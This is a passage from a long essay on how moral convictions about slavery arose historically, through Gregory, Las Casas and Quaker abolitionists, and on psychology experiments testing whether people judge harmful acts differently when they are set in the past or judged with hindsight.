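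In about 350 BC, Aristotle reported in *Politics* that some people thought slavery unjust because the distinction between master and slave existed only by law, not by nature. He disagreed because he thought some people had enough reason to follow another person's thinking but not enough to think for themselves. Yet he admitted that slaves often have the bodies and souls of free men. He also admitted that enslaving prisoners of war could make slaves of people of the highest rank, and that Greeks avoided this conclusion by refusing to call Greeks slaves. He did not name the people he was answering, and we know of their view mainly because he replied to it.

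Scholars disagree about how much Gregory was condemning. Hart (2009), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, writes that no other known ancient text condemns slavery so fiercely. Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as Foil*, reads the sermon as a theological assertion rather than an abolitionist attack, and some scholars think Gregory's real target was the owner's pride. But his questions about the price and the deed apply to a humble buyer as much as to a boastful one, which suggests that pride was not his whole complaint. Breedlove and Fogleman also think the pride reading underplays what he says about freedom. The sermon seems clearly to condemn slavery, although Gregory did not call for a law against it.

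### Las Casas and the licence for 4,000 slaves

Bartolomé de las Casas was a Spanish colonist and priest in the Caribbean who lived for years off the forced labour of Indigenous people. *Thoughts on Bartolome de las Casas OP* traces his change of mind to 1514. In that account, a visit to Cuba by three Dominican missionaries made him doubt the system. Then, while preparing a sermon, he came across a verse in Ecclesiasticus that calls an offering of unjustly acquired goods a mockery. He had heard objections from people he respected and seen the mines and fields for himself, and he now had a principle about stolen goods that applied to his own. He freed his Native slaves and began to preach against Spanish rule.

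Two years later, in 1516, Las Casas proposed bringing in other slaves. His proposal, included in the University of Minnesota's *Bartolome de las Casas' changing view on slavery*, would have compensated owners by letting them hold "Negro and white slaves" from Castile. In *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, a translated chapter of his *History of the Indies*, Las Casas writes that colonists had promised to free their Indians if he got them permission to import a dozen Africans. By his account, the royal council licensed 4,000 for four islands, but the Indians were never freed. He estimated that the colonists eventually brought more than 100,000 Africans to the Indies.

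Las Casas explained that at the time he had believed the Africans were "justly captive". The idea came from Roman law. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told Asterisk that, in this theory, a captor in a just war could have killed his prisoner, so enslaving him was a kind of mercy. Las Casas later learned that the Portuguese had been plundering Guinea without any such excuse, and that the colonists' demand for slaves was leading Africans to wage unjust wars on one another. He concluded that the Africans' captivity was as unjust as the Indians', and that Spanish buyers had caused the sins of the Africans who waged these wars as well as their own.

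So Las Casas changed his mind about the facts. His principle that nobody may keep what was unjustly taken was the same in 1514 as in his old age, and he thought the natural law behind it was common to all nations, whatever their colour. He resembles Tomas more than Nora, since he applied the principle to a new group of people once he knew what had happened to them. But he had been slow to find out. The Spanish historian Ramón Menéndez Pidal accused him of assuming without inquiry that every Portuguese war on Africans was just. Tardieu, who has studied Las Casas and the slave trade, calls the accusation a gross error that any attentive reader of the *History* would notice. Tardieu is right about the older Las Casas, but Las Casas's own confession comes close to admitting that the charge was true of him in 1516.

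His repentance was also more limited than it may appear. In this chapter he condemned slavery because the captures were unjust, and he did not say whether a prisoner from a war that really was just could be enslaved. Gregory's argument, made more than eleven centuries earlier, applied to those prisoners too.

### Quakers and the golden rule

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a two-page protest against slavery to their local meeting. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* (2025) gives the full text. They began by asking whether any reader would like to be sold as a slave for life, and recalled how people at sea feared that a strange ship might be Turkish. They argued that if it was wrong for Turks to enslave Christians, it was worse for Christians to enslave people. They then cited the golden rule and said it applied to everyone,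 whatever their "generation, descent or Colour".

They then made several comparisons. People who agree that stealing is unlawful should not buy stolen goods, and many of the slaves had been stolen. Quakers forbade adultery, yet owners forced it on slaves by taking wives from their husbands and giving them to other men. Pennsylvania offered liberty of conscience, so it ought to offer liberty of the body too, except to evildoers. The four men also asked whether the masters, who belonged to a pacifist church, would take up the sword if the slaves revolted, and whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as the masters had to keep them enslaved. Hills's test of moral understanding includes the ability to apply a reason from one case to a similar one, and these comparisons demonstrate it very well.

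Every Quaker accepted the golden rule, and their founder, George Fox, also insisted that Black and white people were "all of one Blood" and that Christ had died for both. He said this in *Gospel Family-Order*, a sermon he gave to slaveholding Friends in Barbados in 1671. From this he concluded that masters should teach their slaves Christianity. He also thought it would be "very acceptable to the Lord" if masters freed them after a considerable number of years of faithful service. *George Fox's Ambiguous Anti-slavery Legacy* (Frost, 1991) quotes a letter describing the preaching that gives the term as thirty years. On the voyage to Barbados, Fox's ship had fled from what the crew took to be a Turkish vessel coming to enslave them, the same experience the Germantown writers asked their readers to imagine.

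Frost thinks that Fox separated spiritual bondage from physical bondage, so that a gospel of freedom could reach people who remained slaves. Fox blamed the trouble in Barbados on badly ordered families. William Edmundson, who had travelled with him in 1671, seems to have shared these ideas at first, but on a return journey in 1675 he came to think perpetual slavery unlawful. Frost suggests several possible reasons, none of which is a new moral principle. Edmundson may have met a ship carrying 300 Africans and running short of water, he had seen Quakers in Rhode Island oppose the enslavement of Indians, and he may have noticed that Fox's preaching had not improved the slaves' lives.

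Most Quakers believed in the golden rule somewhat as Nora believes that slavery was wrong. They had heard it all their lives, believed it, and applied it where other Quakers did. Mill would have called it a dead dogma. The four men at Germantown believed the same rule but applied it to slavery, which their community had already decided was acceptable.

The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it was not expedient to meddle with it, and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. In the final minute, quoted by Mueller in *Early Protests*, the yearly meeting declined to give a positive judgement because the question had "so general a relation to many other parts". The writers had invited anyone who disagreed to explain how Christians could have such a liberty, but nobody at any of the three meetings tried. The Society of Friends officially denounced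 slavery 88 years later.

The writers are a weaker test than Gregory because they were immigrants. Miami University's *Germantown Protest* (2026) describes them as disturbed to discover that English Quakers in Pennsylvania were keeping Africans as slaves. They told their readers that Pennsylvania surpassed Holland and Germany in this, and that friends at home were horrified. So they defied the consensus in Pennsylvania with the support of one they had brought from home. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Fox was also a visitor from a country without plantations, and he came to a milder conclusion.

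Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had lived in Barbados before he settled in Pennsylvania, published a book in 1737 whose title called slave-keepers apostates, meaning people who have abandoned their religion. Quaker Theology's *All Slave-Keepers That keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates* reprints excerpts from it. Lay held that nobody could keep slaves and remain a Christian, whatever he professed, and he directed this charge above all at the ministers and magistrates whose example spread the practice. On the title page he wished for the happiness of all mankind, "of all colours, and nations, as his own soul", another appeal to the golden rule.

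Lay wrote, correctly, that many true Friends had testified against slavery for many years. In 1693 a breakaway group of Philadelphia Quakers had published a protest that treated inward and outward liberty as inseparable. In 1696 Cadwalader Morgan, who badly needed a labourer, asked other Friends whether he should buy one and got advice both ways. He decided against it because he distrusted his own wish for gain, though he would not condemn the people who did buy. Another Friend, Robert Piles, dreamed that he could not climb a ladder to heaven while he was carrying a black pot. Lay could therefore draw on existing arguments, though Friends had not reached a consensus, and his contribution was mainly to keep pressing the issue. At a Quaker gathering in 1738 he ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, to show his fellow members the blood they were shedding, and they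 disowned him.

His opponents had more obvious motives than Basil or Augustine. William Penn's family bought and sold slaves, and many leading Friends owned them. Frost argues that in 1701 the conservatives who controlled the Philadelphia yearly meeting's press reprinted Fox's sermon to quiet the abolitionists. The sermon could serve that purpose because Fox, although he spoke of all people as being of one blood, had never said that slavery itself was wrong.

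### Seeing the wrong and changing the practice

Brown would not be surprised that so many people held the premises. He told Asterisk that it takes no great moral insight to see that treating a human being as a thing is wrong, and that just about every moral or religious system has included some form of the idea that slavery is "against nature". He thought people who reflected on slavery could see this, but they also saw that the world worked that way, so they found explanations for why this group deserved it or why this system was better than the last. On this account, the memorised belief was mostly that slavery was a fixed part of life. Early opponents lacked allies and any reason to think that objecting would accomplish something.

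Brown's evidence comes mainly from eighteenth-century Britain. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, patriots blamed British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters, and Brown takes both accusations as signs of a guilty conscience. Although people sometimes accuse an enemy of things they don't mind themselves, neither side would have made the accusation if it had expected the public not to care. The Revolution then made slavery a useful subject for politicians who had all preferred to keep quiet about it. Around the same time, people began to see the claim that slaves were prisoners mercifully spared by their captors as a convenient fiction. Opponents of the slave trade condemned it while it was still booming and profitable.

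Brown also thinks Quakers changed their minds more easily than other churches because they had no fixed orthodoxy and made room for dissenters. That may explain why they condemned slavery before other churches did, but they took most of a century to do so and expelled Lay during that time.

His account fits Aristotle less well, because Aristotle thought slavery was good for the slave, not a regrettable fact of life. Not everyone who eventually opposed slavery held the principles we might expect, either. Brown points out that nearly all European abolitionists believed in racial inferiority in some form, and that they did not ask enslaved people what they wanted.

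The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes this last failing central. In *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she argues that people do not find out what is right just by thinking hard. As a contractualist, she holds that the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could agree to live under. What people can accept is partly an empirical question, so philosophers, who are few and mostly comfortable, are badly placed to answer it alone.

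Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, who in 1781 argued that slavery violated the slaves' rights. Because he feared for the economy and the owners' fortunes, he wanted to end it so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have stayed enslaved for decades. Yet he thought women should have equal rights at once, because denying them those rights was unjust. Anderson infers that he was biased, since he held the same principle in both cases but let the cost to other people delay it only for the slaves.

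Slaveholders often claimed that slaves were happier than workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves steadily escaped to the North, while no comparable number of free workers went south to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools, left plantations without a pass, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs, and she interprets each act as a declaration that they did not accept slavery. Abolitionists petitioned and boycotted sugar. She thinks the powerful take an objection seriously only after resistance disrupts their lives.

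Gregory looks like a counterexample, since he appears to have reached his view of slavery through the Bible and argument. Anderson could fairly answer that one sermon freed hardly anyone, but that concerns how a belief spreads, not how someone comes to hold it. She also says that one or two people disliking slavery is not much evidence that it is wrong, whereas hundreds of thousands organising against it is very strong evidence. This seems mistaken about Gregory, whose argument would have been no better if a crowd had agreed with it. Defenders of slavery had crowds too in the 1850s. Catherine Wilson raises a similar doubt in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, where she lists objections to the idea that such truths are timeless. She asks how the few ancient opponents of slavery could have been justified before their arguments had been set against the other side's and won. Aristotle's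 discussion shows that the arguments had at least been set against each other. The opponents lost in the sense that most people went on believing Aristotle, but that is little evidence of which side had the better reasons.

Anderson's argument is stronger when it concerns what the slaves themselves did, because they knew what slavery was like. But that evidence was available before the nineteenth century. Las Casas reported that Africans on Hispaniola fled the sugar mills in gangs and killed Spaniards to escape, and he listed this as one more plague on the island's small towns. Colonists who saw it every year treated it as a security problem. The Germantown writers needed only to imagine a revolt to ask whether the slaves would be in the right. People saw the evidence through conflict, which was sometimes violent, but they still had to be willing to interpret it as a complaint.

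### Whether not knowing was an excuse

As Harman reports, the philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks moral ignorance can excuse people, so he resists blaming everyone who failed to see that slavery was wrong just because a few others saw it. He supports this with two cases. One is the ancient slaveholder discussed earlier, who wants to be good and has never heard an argument against slavery. The other is an American father in the 1950s who pays for his son to go to college but not his daughter, because he sincerely thinks college matters only for future breadwinners. On this view, the slaveholder has much the same excuse as the surgeon who had never heard of germs.

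Rosen needs to claim only that a person could fail to see that slavery was wrong after doing everything we could fairly ask of him, even if the truth was within reach. Gregory's example doesn't refute this. Gregory was a brilliant bishop who spent his life interpreting Genesis, and his equally gifted brother did not come to see that slavery was wrong. It would be harsh to hold a farmer with two slaves to Gregory's standard.

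Michele Moody-Adams doubts that the typical slaveholder was like this. She thinks that much of what passes for moral ignorance is affected ignorance, which a person maintains by choosing not to find out what he could and should know. If she is right, the truth was easy to find, and we should expect people to have avoided the question more often than they honestly got it wrong. The Quaker meetings of 1688 fit her description closely. They agreed that the matter was grave and found no fault with the argument, but they passed it on. Las Casas similarly complained that new members of the royal council were ignorant of the law they were obliged to know. He held himself to the same standard, and feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God.

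Augustine is harder to describe as a case of affected ignorance, because he himself asked how slavery could be just. He gave a bad answer, which happened to suit the society he lived in. If we called that affected ignorance too, the term would cover every convenient mistake and would no longer mean that the person had chosen not to know.

Harman thinks that even an honest moral mistake is no excuse, because the person who makes it cares too little about what matters. She contrasts the slaveholder with Anne, who puts poison in Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. Anne is blameless if she had no warning, but she might not be if her roommate had told her about the rat poison while she wasn't listening. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, whereas the slaveholder knows that he is keeping slaves.

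Las Casas falls between the two. In 1516 he did not know how the Portuguese had acquired the people he was asking for, and to that extent he was like Anne. Whether he was blameless depends on whether he had ignored a warning. He had some reason to ask about Portuguese claims to Africans, because he had just learned how weak Spanish claims to the Indians were.

Harman's other examples include Dawn, who was raised never to lie. When a furious man asks whether her friend is hiding upstairs, she tells him the truth, and he beats the friend up. Harman thinks the friend is right to resent Dawn, however sincere she was. Unlike the slaveholder in Rosen's example, who has never met anyone who disagrees with him, Dawn knows that most people would have lied. Harman replies that anyone who excuses the slaveholder because he formed his belief responsibly must also excuse Dawn, since she formed hers responsibly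 too. A defender of Rosen could say that Dawn is more blameworthy because she knew about the disagreement.

Of the three, Harman makes the strongest claim about how widely moral evidence is available, since her proposal that ordinary life provides it has to apply to slaveholders too. She does not say that the evidence is easy to use. On her view, a person can listen to every argument he hears, think for a reasonable time and still get morality disastrously wrong. He has then behaved responsibly but believed something his evidence did not support.

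Gregory's list of what master and slave share (the same air, the same griefs, the same death) is the kind of evidence she has in mind, and any slaveholder could have made it. But Basil, Augustine and Fox were thoughtful men who made most of the same list and had the premises in writing, and each still avoided the conclusion that slavery was wrong. If the truth was available to them, it was available as a proof is to anyone who knows the axioms. That is enough to show that a person could reach the conviction without our consensus, but it doesn't seem enough to justify blaming everyone equally for not reaching it.

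The excuse must also get weaker as objections become harder to miss. It is strongest for a slaveholder in a Greek village whom nobody had ever challenged. A Philadelphia Quaker who still owned slaves in 1738 could read the argument against it in a book by a fellow Quaker, who called slaveholders apostates on the title page.

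## The whipped sailor: judging the same act in another century

Gregory and the Germantown Quakers condemned a practice that people around them accepted. Psychologists have studied a related case, in which people today judge the same act twice, once set in the present and once in a past when nearly everybody approved of it. Someone who condemns the act only in the present may be judging it by what people think of it rather than by what it does to anyone.

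The method goes back to Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who disagreed with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, about young children. Kohlberg thought that until the age of about six, children understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that adults punish. On that view, a small child should see no important difference between hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school. In the 1970s Turiel designed a test of this, the moral/conventional task, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. An experimenter tells a child a short story, for instance about a girl who pushes another child off a swing, and then asks

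1. whether what she did was wrong;
2. whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it;
3. whether it would be wrong in another school or country, or at another time;
4. why it was wrong.

By age four, most children distinguish the two kinds of case. They say that pushing someone off a swing would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Researchers later got much the same answers from adults, and from people of many nationalities and religions.

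Turiel concluded that people treat rules against harm, injustice and violations of rights as holding everywhere and always. *The bridges between 'is' and 'ought'* (Quintelier, 2011) quotes his remark that nobody today would say that slavery "was morally right in the 1800s but morally wrong now" just because the consensus had changed.

He also thought that children could work this out for themselves. A child who sees the fall knows from her own experience that pain is bad. She compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had pushed, and concludes that people shouldn't push each other. If this is right, convictions about simple harms are principled almost from the start. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the conclusion doesn't follow from the child's preference that nobody get hurt. She needs a further premise, and she may have learned it from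 her parents.

In Turiel's task, only the people in the story live under different rules. The person answering keeps all her background knowledge, so the task doesn't quite test robustness. Nora would easily pass on slavery, because she has memorised that slavery was wrong in the past. The task should reveal more when it concerns an act she has no memorised answer for.

### Five lashes

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed that the harms in these studies all came from the schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They wrote nine pairs of stories, most of them about adults, and put them online as the "Four Minute Morality Survey". Most of the 1,635 adults who completed it lived in the United States. Each read one pair, in random order.

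One pair concerned a drunken sailor. Participants read that three centuries ago "whipping was a common practice in most navies and on cargo ships". No law forbade it, and "almost everyone thought that whipping was an appropriate way to discipline sailors" for disobedience or being drunk on duty. Mr Williams, an officer on a cargo ship of that period, finds a man drunk on watch. Once the man is sober, Williams punishes him by "giving him 5 lashes with a whip". Participants answered yes or no to "Is it OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor?" They also rated Williams's behaviour from 0 ("Not at all bad") to 9 ("Very bad").

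The other story is set on "a large modern American cargo ship in 2004". Mr Adams finds that a sailor who should have been monitoring the radar screen is drunk, and gives him the same five lashes. Participants answered the same two questions about him.

*On the Morality of Harm*, by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, reports that about 10 per cent of participants accepted the modern whipping and about 50 per cent accepted the old one. At most 10 per cent can have accepted both, so at least 40 per cent must have accepted the old whipping and condemned the modern one. Critics who counted each person's pair of answers found that 41 per cent did so.

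The results for slavery were very different. Participants read one story that described slaves as important to the economy and society of ancient Greece and Rome, and another that described them as important to the economy of the American South 200 years ago. Eleven per cent said slavery was OK in Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent said it was OK in the South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, which seems too strong. It is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it is only four percentage points, and only about 5 per cent of participants condemned American slavery while accepting ancient slavery.

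We can't tell from the survey why so many people changed their verdict about whipping and so few about slavery. Slavery may be a much worse wrong, one that hardly anything could justify. Or participants may already have had an answer about slavery, since schools teach that it was wrong at the time, whereas few people have heard anyone judge naval discipline. The stories also differ. In the sailor story, participants read that almost everyone approved of whipping, and they could easily take this as a hint to make allowances. The slavery stories leave out what people thought, so participants had to rely on their own present-day picture of the period.

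Kelly and colleagues also report in a footnote that the order of the stories had a significant effect in all but three of their scenarios, though they aren't sure how to interpret this. At the least, some people's verdict on one story depended on whether they had just judged the other.

### Whether the two whippings were the same act

Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, objected that many participants had thought the harm in these stories justified, so their answers are weak evidence of how people treat harm they consider wrong. They proposed that people judge a harmful act wrong everywhere when they see it as an injustice or a violation of someone's rights. They also repeated part of the survey with samples about a fifth or a sixth as large. Only 16 per cent of their participants accepted the old whipping while condemning the new one, and nobody made this distinction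 between the two cases of slavery.

Stich and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that a person can think an act both harmful and wrong without thinking it wrong everywhere, which even 16 per cent is enough to show. They had never claimed that most adults see nothing wrong with harm. They also thought the new proposal close to trivial. Some rights are local. At the time, a 15-year-old could get a driving licence in New Zealand but had to wait until 18 in India, and nobody thought the Indian rule violated a universal right. The proposal must therefore concern rights that people believe everyone has at all times. But then it amounts only to the claim that someone who believes an act violates such a right will, if she is consistent, say it was wrong in the past too.

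That is a fair reply in a dispute about Turiel, but why a participant accepted the old whipping matters a good deal for the question of memorised convictions. She may have thought the facts were different. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, points out that the sailor is being punished for endangering the ship, so he is not an innocent victim. Someone could hold both that no authority can make it right to hurt an innocent person and that the authorities should decide how severe punishments are. Rosas doesn't think this explains the answers about slavery, which he sets aside as a difficult challenge for Turiel's view.

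Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in moral/conventional studies*, set out a further reason the philosopher Ben Fraser gives for treating the ships differently. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober, and everybody on board could have died if he missed a rock. A participant might believe that harming someone is permissible when it is the only way to achieve something important enough. She would then accept the old whipping and condemn the new one because the facts relevant to her principle had changed along with the consensus, and she would be as principled as Tomas.

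In an earlier experiment, Quintelier and her colleagues removed this difference. They described two ships sailing in international waters in 2010, both with American crews and both under the flag of a country whose law lets officers punish sailors by whipping them or withholding food. On one ship the officers always use the whip, and everyone on board thinks it appropriate. On the other they always withhold food, and nobody approves of whipping. An officer on each ship then gives a drunken sailor five lashes. The 1,024 participants, mostly from the United States and India, said whether each whipping was morally permissible and why.

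Among participants who read about both the practice and the opinion on each ship, 43 per cent accepted both whippings, 40 per cent condemned both, and 15 per cent condemned the whipping only where it went against custom. The rest condemned it only where it was customary. When the stories mentioned the practice but not the opinion, 11 per cent condemned only the unusual whipping. The samples and wording differ from those of the 2007 survey, so the comparison is rough, but 15 per cent is far below the 41 per cent found then. Much of the original difference may have come from beliefs about what life at sea used to require.

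Comparing the ships also contributed to the effect. Each participant judged the ships one after the other, so Quintelier could analyse the first answers separately. Among people who had read about only one ship, those whose ship had a custom of whipping were barely more likely to accept it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was clear only in the second answers, after people had seen that the practice differed between the ships.

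Most of the people who switched gave reasons that Quintelier classed as conventional, while those who condemned both whippings mostly mentioned harm, justice or rights. She infers that the switchers treated whipping as merely a matter of convention. I doubt this follows, because her category of conventional reasons included consent. One example in her coding scheme is that everyone who might be whipped, including the drunken sailor, thought it better than the alternatives. A principled person could give weight to that consent without deferring to custom, because a man who has knowingly accepted a punishment has less to complain about when he receives it. Customs and consent tend to change together, so it is hard for an experimenter to vary one without the other.

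Slavery also differs from whipping in who "everyone" includes. In a story where everyone on a ship approved of whipping, "everyone" can include the sailors, but a story where everyone in Charleston approved of slavery has left out the slaves.

### Seven clear wrongs in seven societies

If the trouble with the sailor case is that people can excuse the whipping, researchers can ask about acts that are harder to excuse. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) did this in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, with 237 adults from seven groups. Five groups lived in small-scale societies: the Tsimane' and Shuar of South America, the Yasawa of Fiji, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Melanesia. The other two came from the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa and from cities in California.

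The researchers read out seven short stories in the local language. In each of them a man does one of these things:

- steals a stranger's money;
- beats his wife without provocation;
- injures a friend who had hurt him by accident;
- cheats a stranger in a market;
- spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief;
- starts a fight and bribes a witness, so that the other man is punished;
- rapes a woman he doesn't know.

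Participants rated what he did on a five-point scale from "Extremely Bad" to "Extremely Good". They then rated it again as if an important person had said it was not bad, as if it had happened long ago, and finally as if it had happened far away in another society. The analysis covered only acts that a participant had first called bad or extremely bad, about 95 per cent of them. In all seven societies, people condemned the acts less severely when they had happened long ago. The effect was strongest in the Ukrainian village and weakest among the Yasawa, with the Californians in between.

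Fessler and colleagues had predicted this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a neighbour can deter him from harming you and show others that you are worth cooperating with. Condemning someone who died centuries ago achieves very little, so they expected natural selection to have produced weaker disapproval of distant acts, but not acceptance of them.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, praised the choice of stories but counted the answers differently. They measured how often people who had called an act wrong still called it wrong when it had happened in the distant past. The table gives that figure for each society, followed by the percentage of answers that became no less severe.

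| Society | Still wrong in the past | No softer in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 77% | 59% |
| Shuar | 92% | 78% |
| Karo Batak | 91% | 67% |
| Storozhnitsa | 89% | 56% |
| Sursurunga | 97% | 81% |
| Yasawa | 86% | 75% |
| California | 90% | 81% |

In every society a large majority still judged the act bad, and a smaller majority condemned it at least as strongly as before. Piazza and Sousa concluded that people treat injustice as wrong at all times. They gave little weight to a shift from "extremely bad" to "bad". On average across all three changes to the story, 16 per cent of the answers that stayed on the "bad" side of the scale became milder and 10 per cent became harsher.

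Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory had never predicted reversals, only milder condemnation. They reanalysed the data using just two categories, wrong and not wrong, and still found the effect overall and in six of the seven societies. They also argued that the comparison that matters is between people who judged the act less harshly when it was set in the past and people who judged it more harshly. The first group was on average more than nine times as large. They wrote that if a quarter of people worldwide were afraid of a rubber snake but not of a frayed electrical cord, we could reasonably infer an evolved fear of snakes, even though most people stayed calm.

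A ratio of nine to one is hard to reconcile with one of 16 to 10, even allowing for the first ratio covering only the past and including people who dropped the verdict altogether. The first ratio is also less impressive than it looks, because people who began at "extremely bad" could not become more severe. Even careless or random changes of answer would therefore have produced more softening than hardening.

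For Turiel's task, both sides can be partly right. Some people withdraw their verdict that an act was wrong if it happened long ago, and many more keep the verdict but condemn the act less. Robustness concerns only verdicts, so Piazza and Sousa's first count is more relevant here. In that count, most participants did not think that distance in time made a plain injustice acceptable.

### The relativism of distance

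Kelly and colleagues expected people to judge the past differently partly because of a view held by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams distinguished between real and notional confrontations with another way of life. A confrontation is real if we could adopt the other way of life in our actual circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Otherwise it is notional. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, for example. Williams thought that in such cases we may decline to judge the way of life as a whole to be right or wrong, because no choice of ours depends on the answer. He called this the relativism of distance.

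Williams's view doesn't apply to people who merely live far away. He thought that all confrontations between living cultures are now real, because those cultures have to deal with each other. So he would not have thought Fessler's participants were justified in judging acts in other present-day societies more mildly. He also suggested that justice might be an exception even for the past, since we still have some reason to take older ideas of justice seriously. That would put slavery largely outside the relativism of distance.

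The survey results fit this view only loosely. Williams was writing about whole outlooks, while the participants judged single acts. More importantly, he thought we could *refrain* from judging a distant society, whereas saying it was OK for the officer to whip the sailor is a favourable judgement. Participants could only answer yes or no, so one who thought she had no business judging an officer of three centuries ago had no way to say so. Some of the 50 per cent who said yes may have meant something closer to "it's not for me to say".

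Someone can also decline to judge the past and still hold a conviction on principle. Tomas could think that asking about right and wrong in the Bronze Age has no practical point, and still recognise what is wrong with the brickworks before anyone tells him. He might also have thought through his view about the scope of moral judgement.

### What a milder judgement can mean

People may judge the past less harshly because they hold a memorised rule. Suppose a participant condemns whipping on a modern ship only because everybody she knows condemns it. When she is told that everybody used to approve of it, she loses her only reason to object to past whippings and accepts them. Quintelier's 15 per cent may include such people. But someone with a general view, for example that a crew should settle its own discipline, could give the same answers, and she could also apply that view to a ship nobody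 had asked her about.

A constant verdict also doesn't show that a conviction is principled. Nora condemns slavery in every century because she learned that it was wrong in every century. If she had instead learned another popular view, that we shouldn't judge the past by our standards, she would have repeated that. Her survey answers would have changed without any change in her understanding of slavery.

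The participants may also have been describing the past instead of judging it. Someone who says it was OK to whip a sailor 300 years ago may mean that people then thought so. Fessler and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they thought it unlikely for two reasons. First, people often imagine that the past was more virtuous than the present, which should have made their reports of past opinion harsher. Second, judgments softened more for some acts than for others, whereas people reporting the morals of a past age should have softened evenly. The second reason isn't convincing, because a participant might well believe that her ancestors tolerated wife-beating but not theft.

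Participants' ratings may also reflect how much they blame the person, not only how wrong they think the act was. Someone may think that a whipping wronged the sailor just as much in 1704 as in 2004, but blame the officer less because he did what everyone had taught him was proper. Rosen and Harman disagree about whether she should blame him less. She can't express both judgements on the rating scales. Kelly and colleagues asked how bad Mr Williams's behaviour was, and Fessler and colleagues asked how bad it was that the man did what he did. To check that people were thinking about morality, Fessler's team also asked how each act would affect the man's reputation as a good or bad person. The two ratings were correlated in every society, which suggests that participants were thinking about morality, but we would also expect this if they had been rating the man as much as the act.

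A few more questions would help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose we told a participant who accepted the whipping on the old ship that another captain in the same port kept his lookouts just as sober by docking their pay. If she had accepted the whipping because she thought it necessary for safety, she should now change her mind. If custom was her reason, the other captain's method should not affect her judgment, but she should object once she hears that most crews had come to regard whipping as barbaric. We could also ask her separately whether the officer wronged the sailor and how much she blames him. If she says that he wronged the sailor but she hardly blames him, her "OK" was an excuse for the officer, and she thought the whipping wrong all along.

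## Judging an act with and without knowing how it turned out

The survey about whipping varied the century and, with it, what people at the time thought of whipping. Other psychologists have kept the setting the same and varied only what participants know about later events. A verdict that depends on how things turned out isn't robust with respect to the outcome, which is one of the things a traveller to Charleston would have to forget.

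The method goes back to experiments on prediction that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited them, while the British suffered from the heat and cold. One group of students estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that named one of these as the true result, which was false for three of the four groups.

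Students who had read no result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. A reported Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that result from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, and in every one, people who believed the reported outcome had happened thought it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported result also affected which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

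Psychologists now call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. Some of the shift could be reasonable, because a person who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought. But she can't reasonably think she would have given the same estimate without hearing it. Fischhoff tested this by asking new students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result, which is much like what George asks of his students about slavery. They still put the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the result, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Either the students didn't notice that the result had influenced them, or they couldn't undo its influence.

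Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. An entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success (Chen and colleagues, 2021, with 890 participants) and two failures (2024 and 2025). But researchers who study moral judgement have since found the same shift in probability estimates several times, with hundreds of participants, so the effect seems real, at least for short stories about risky choices.

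### Six dilemmas and three states of knowledge

Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight* (2017), adapted Fischhoff's design to ask whether an act was morally permissible. They analysed answers from 671 Americans, who each read one of six dilemmas. In every dilemma, a government or an expert could act to prevent one harm but might cause another.

| Action | Harm it might prevent | Possible side effect |
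|---|---|---|
| Growing a new genetically modified corn | A famine | Allergies, disease and damage to food chains |
| Vaccinating people in many countries against a new flu | Severe infections and deaths | Severe or fatal reactions to the vaccine |
| Threatening a kidnapper with pain | Finding the kidnapped boy too late | The kidnapper's acquittal |
| Recommending regular breast screening | Finding cancers too late | False diagnoses and needless surgery |
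| Building a dam | Devastating floods | Worse and more expensive drinking water |
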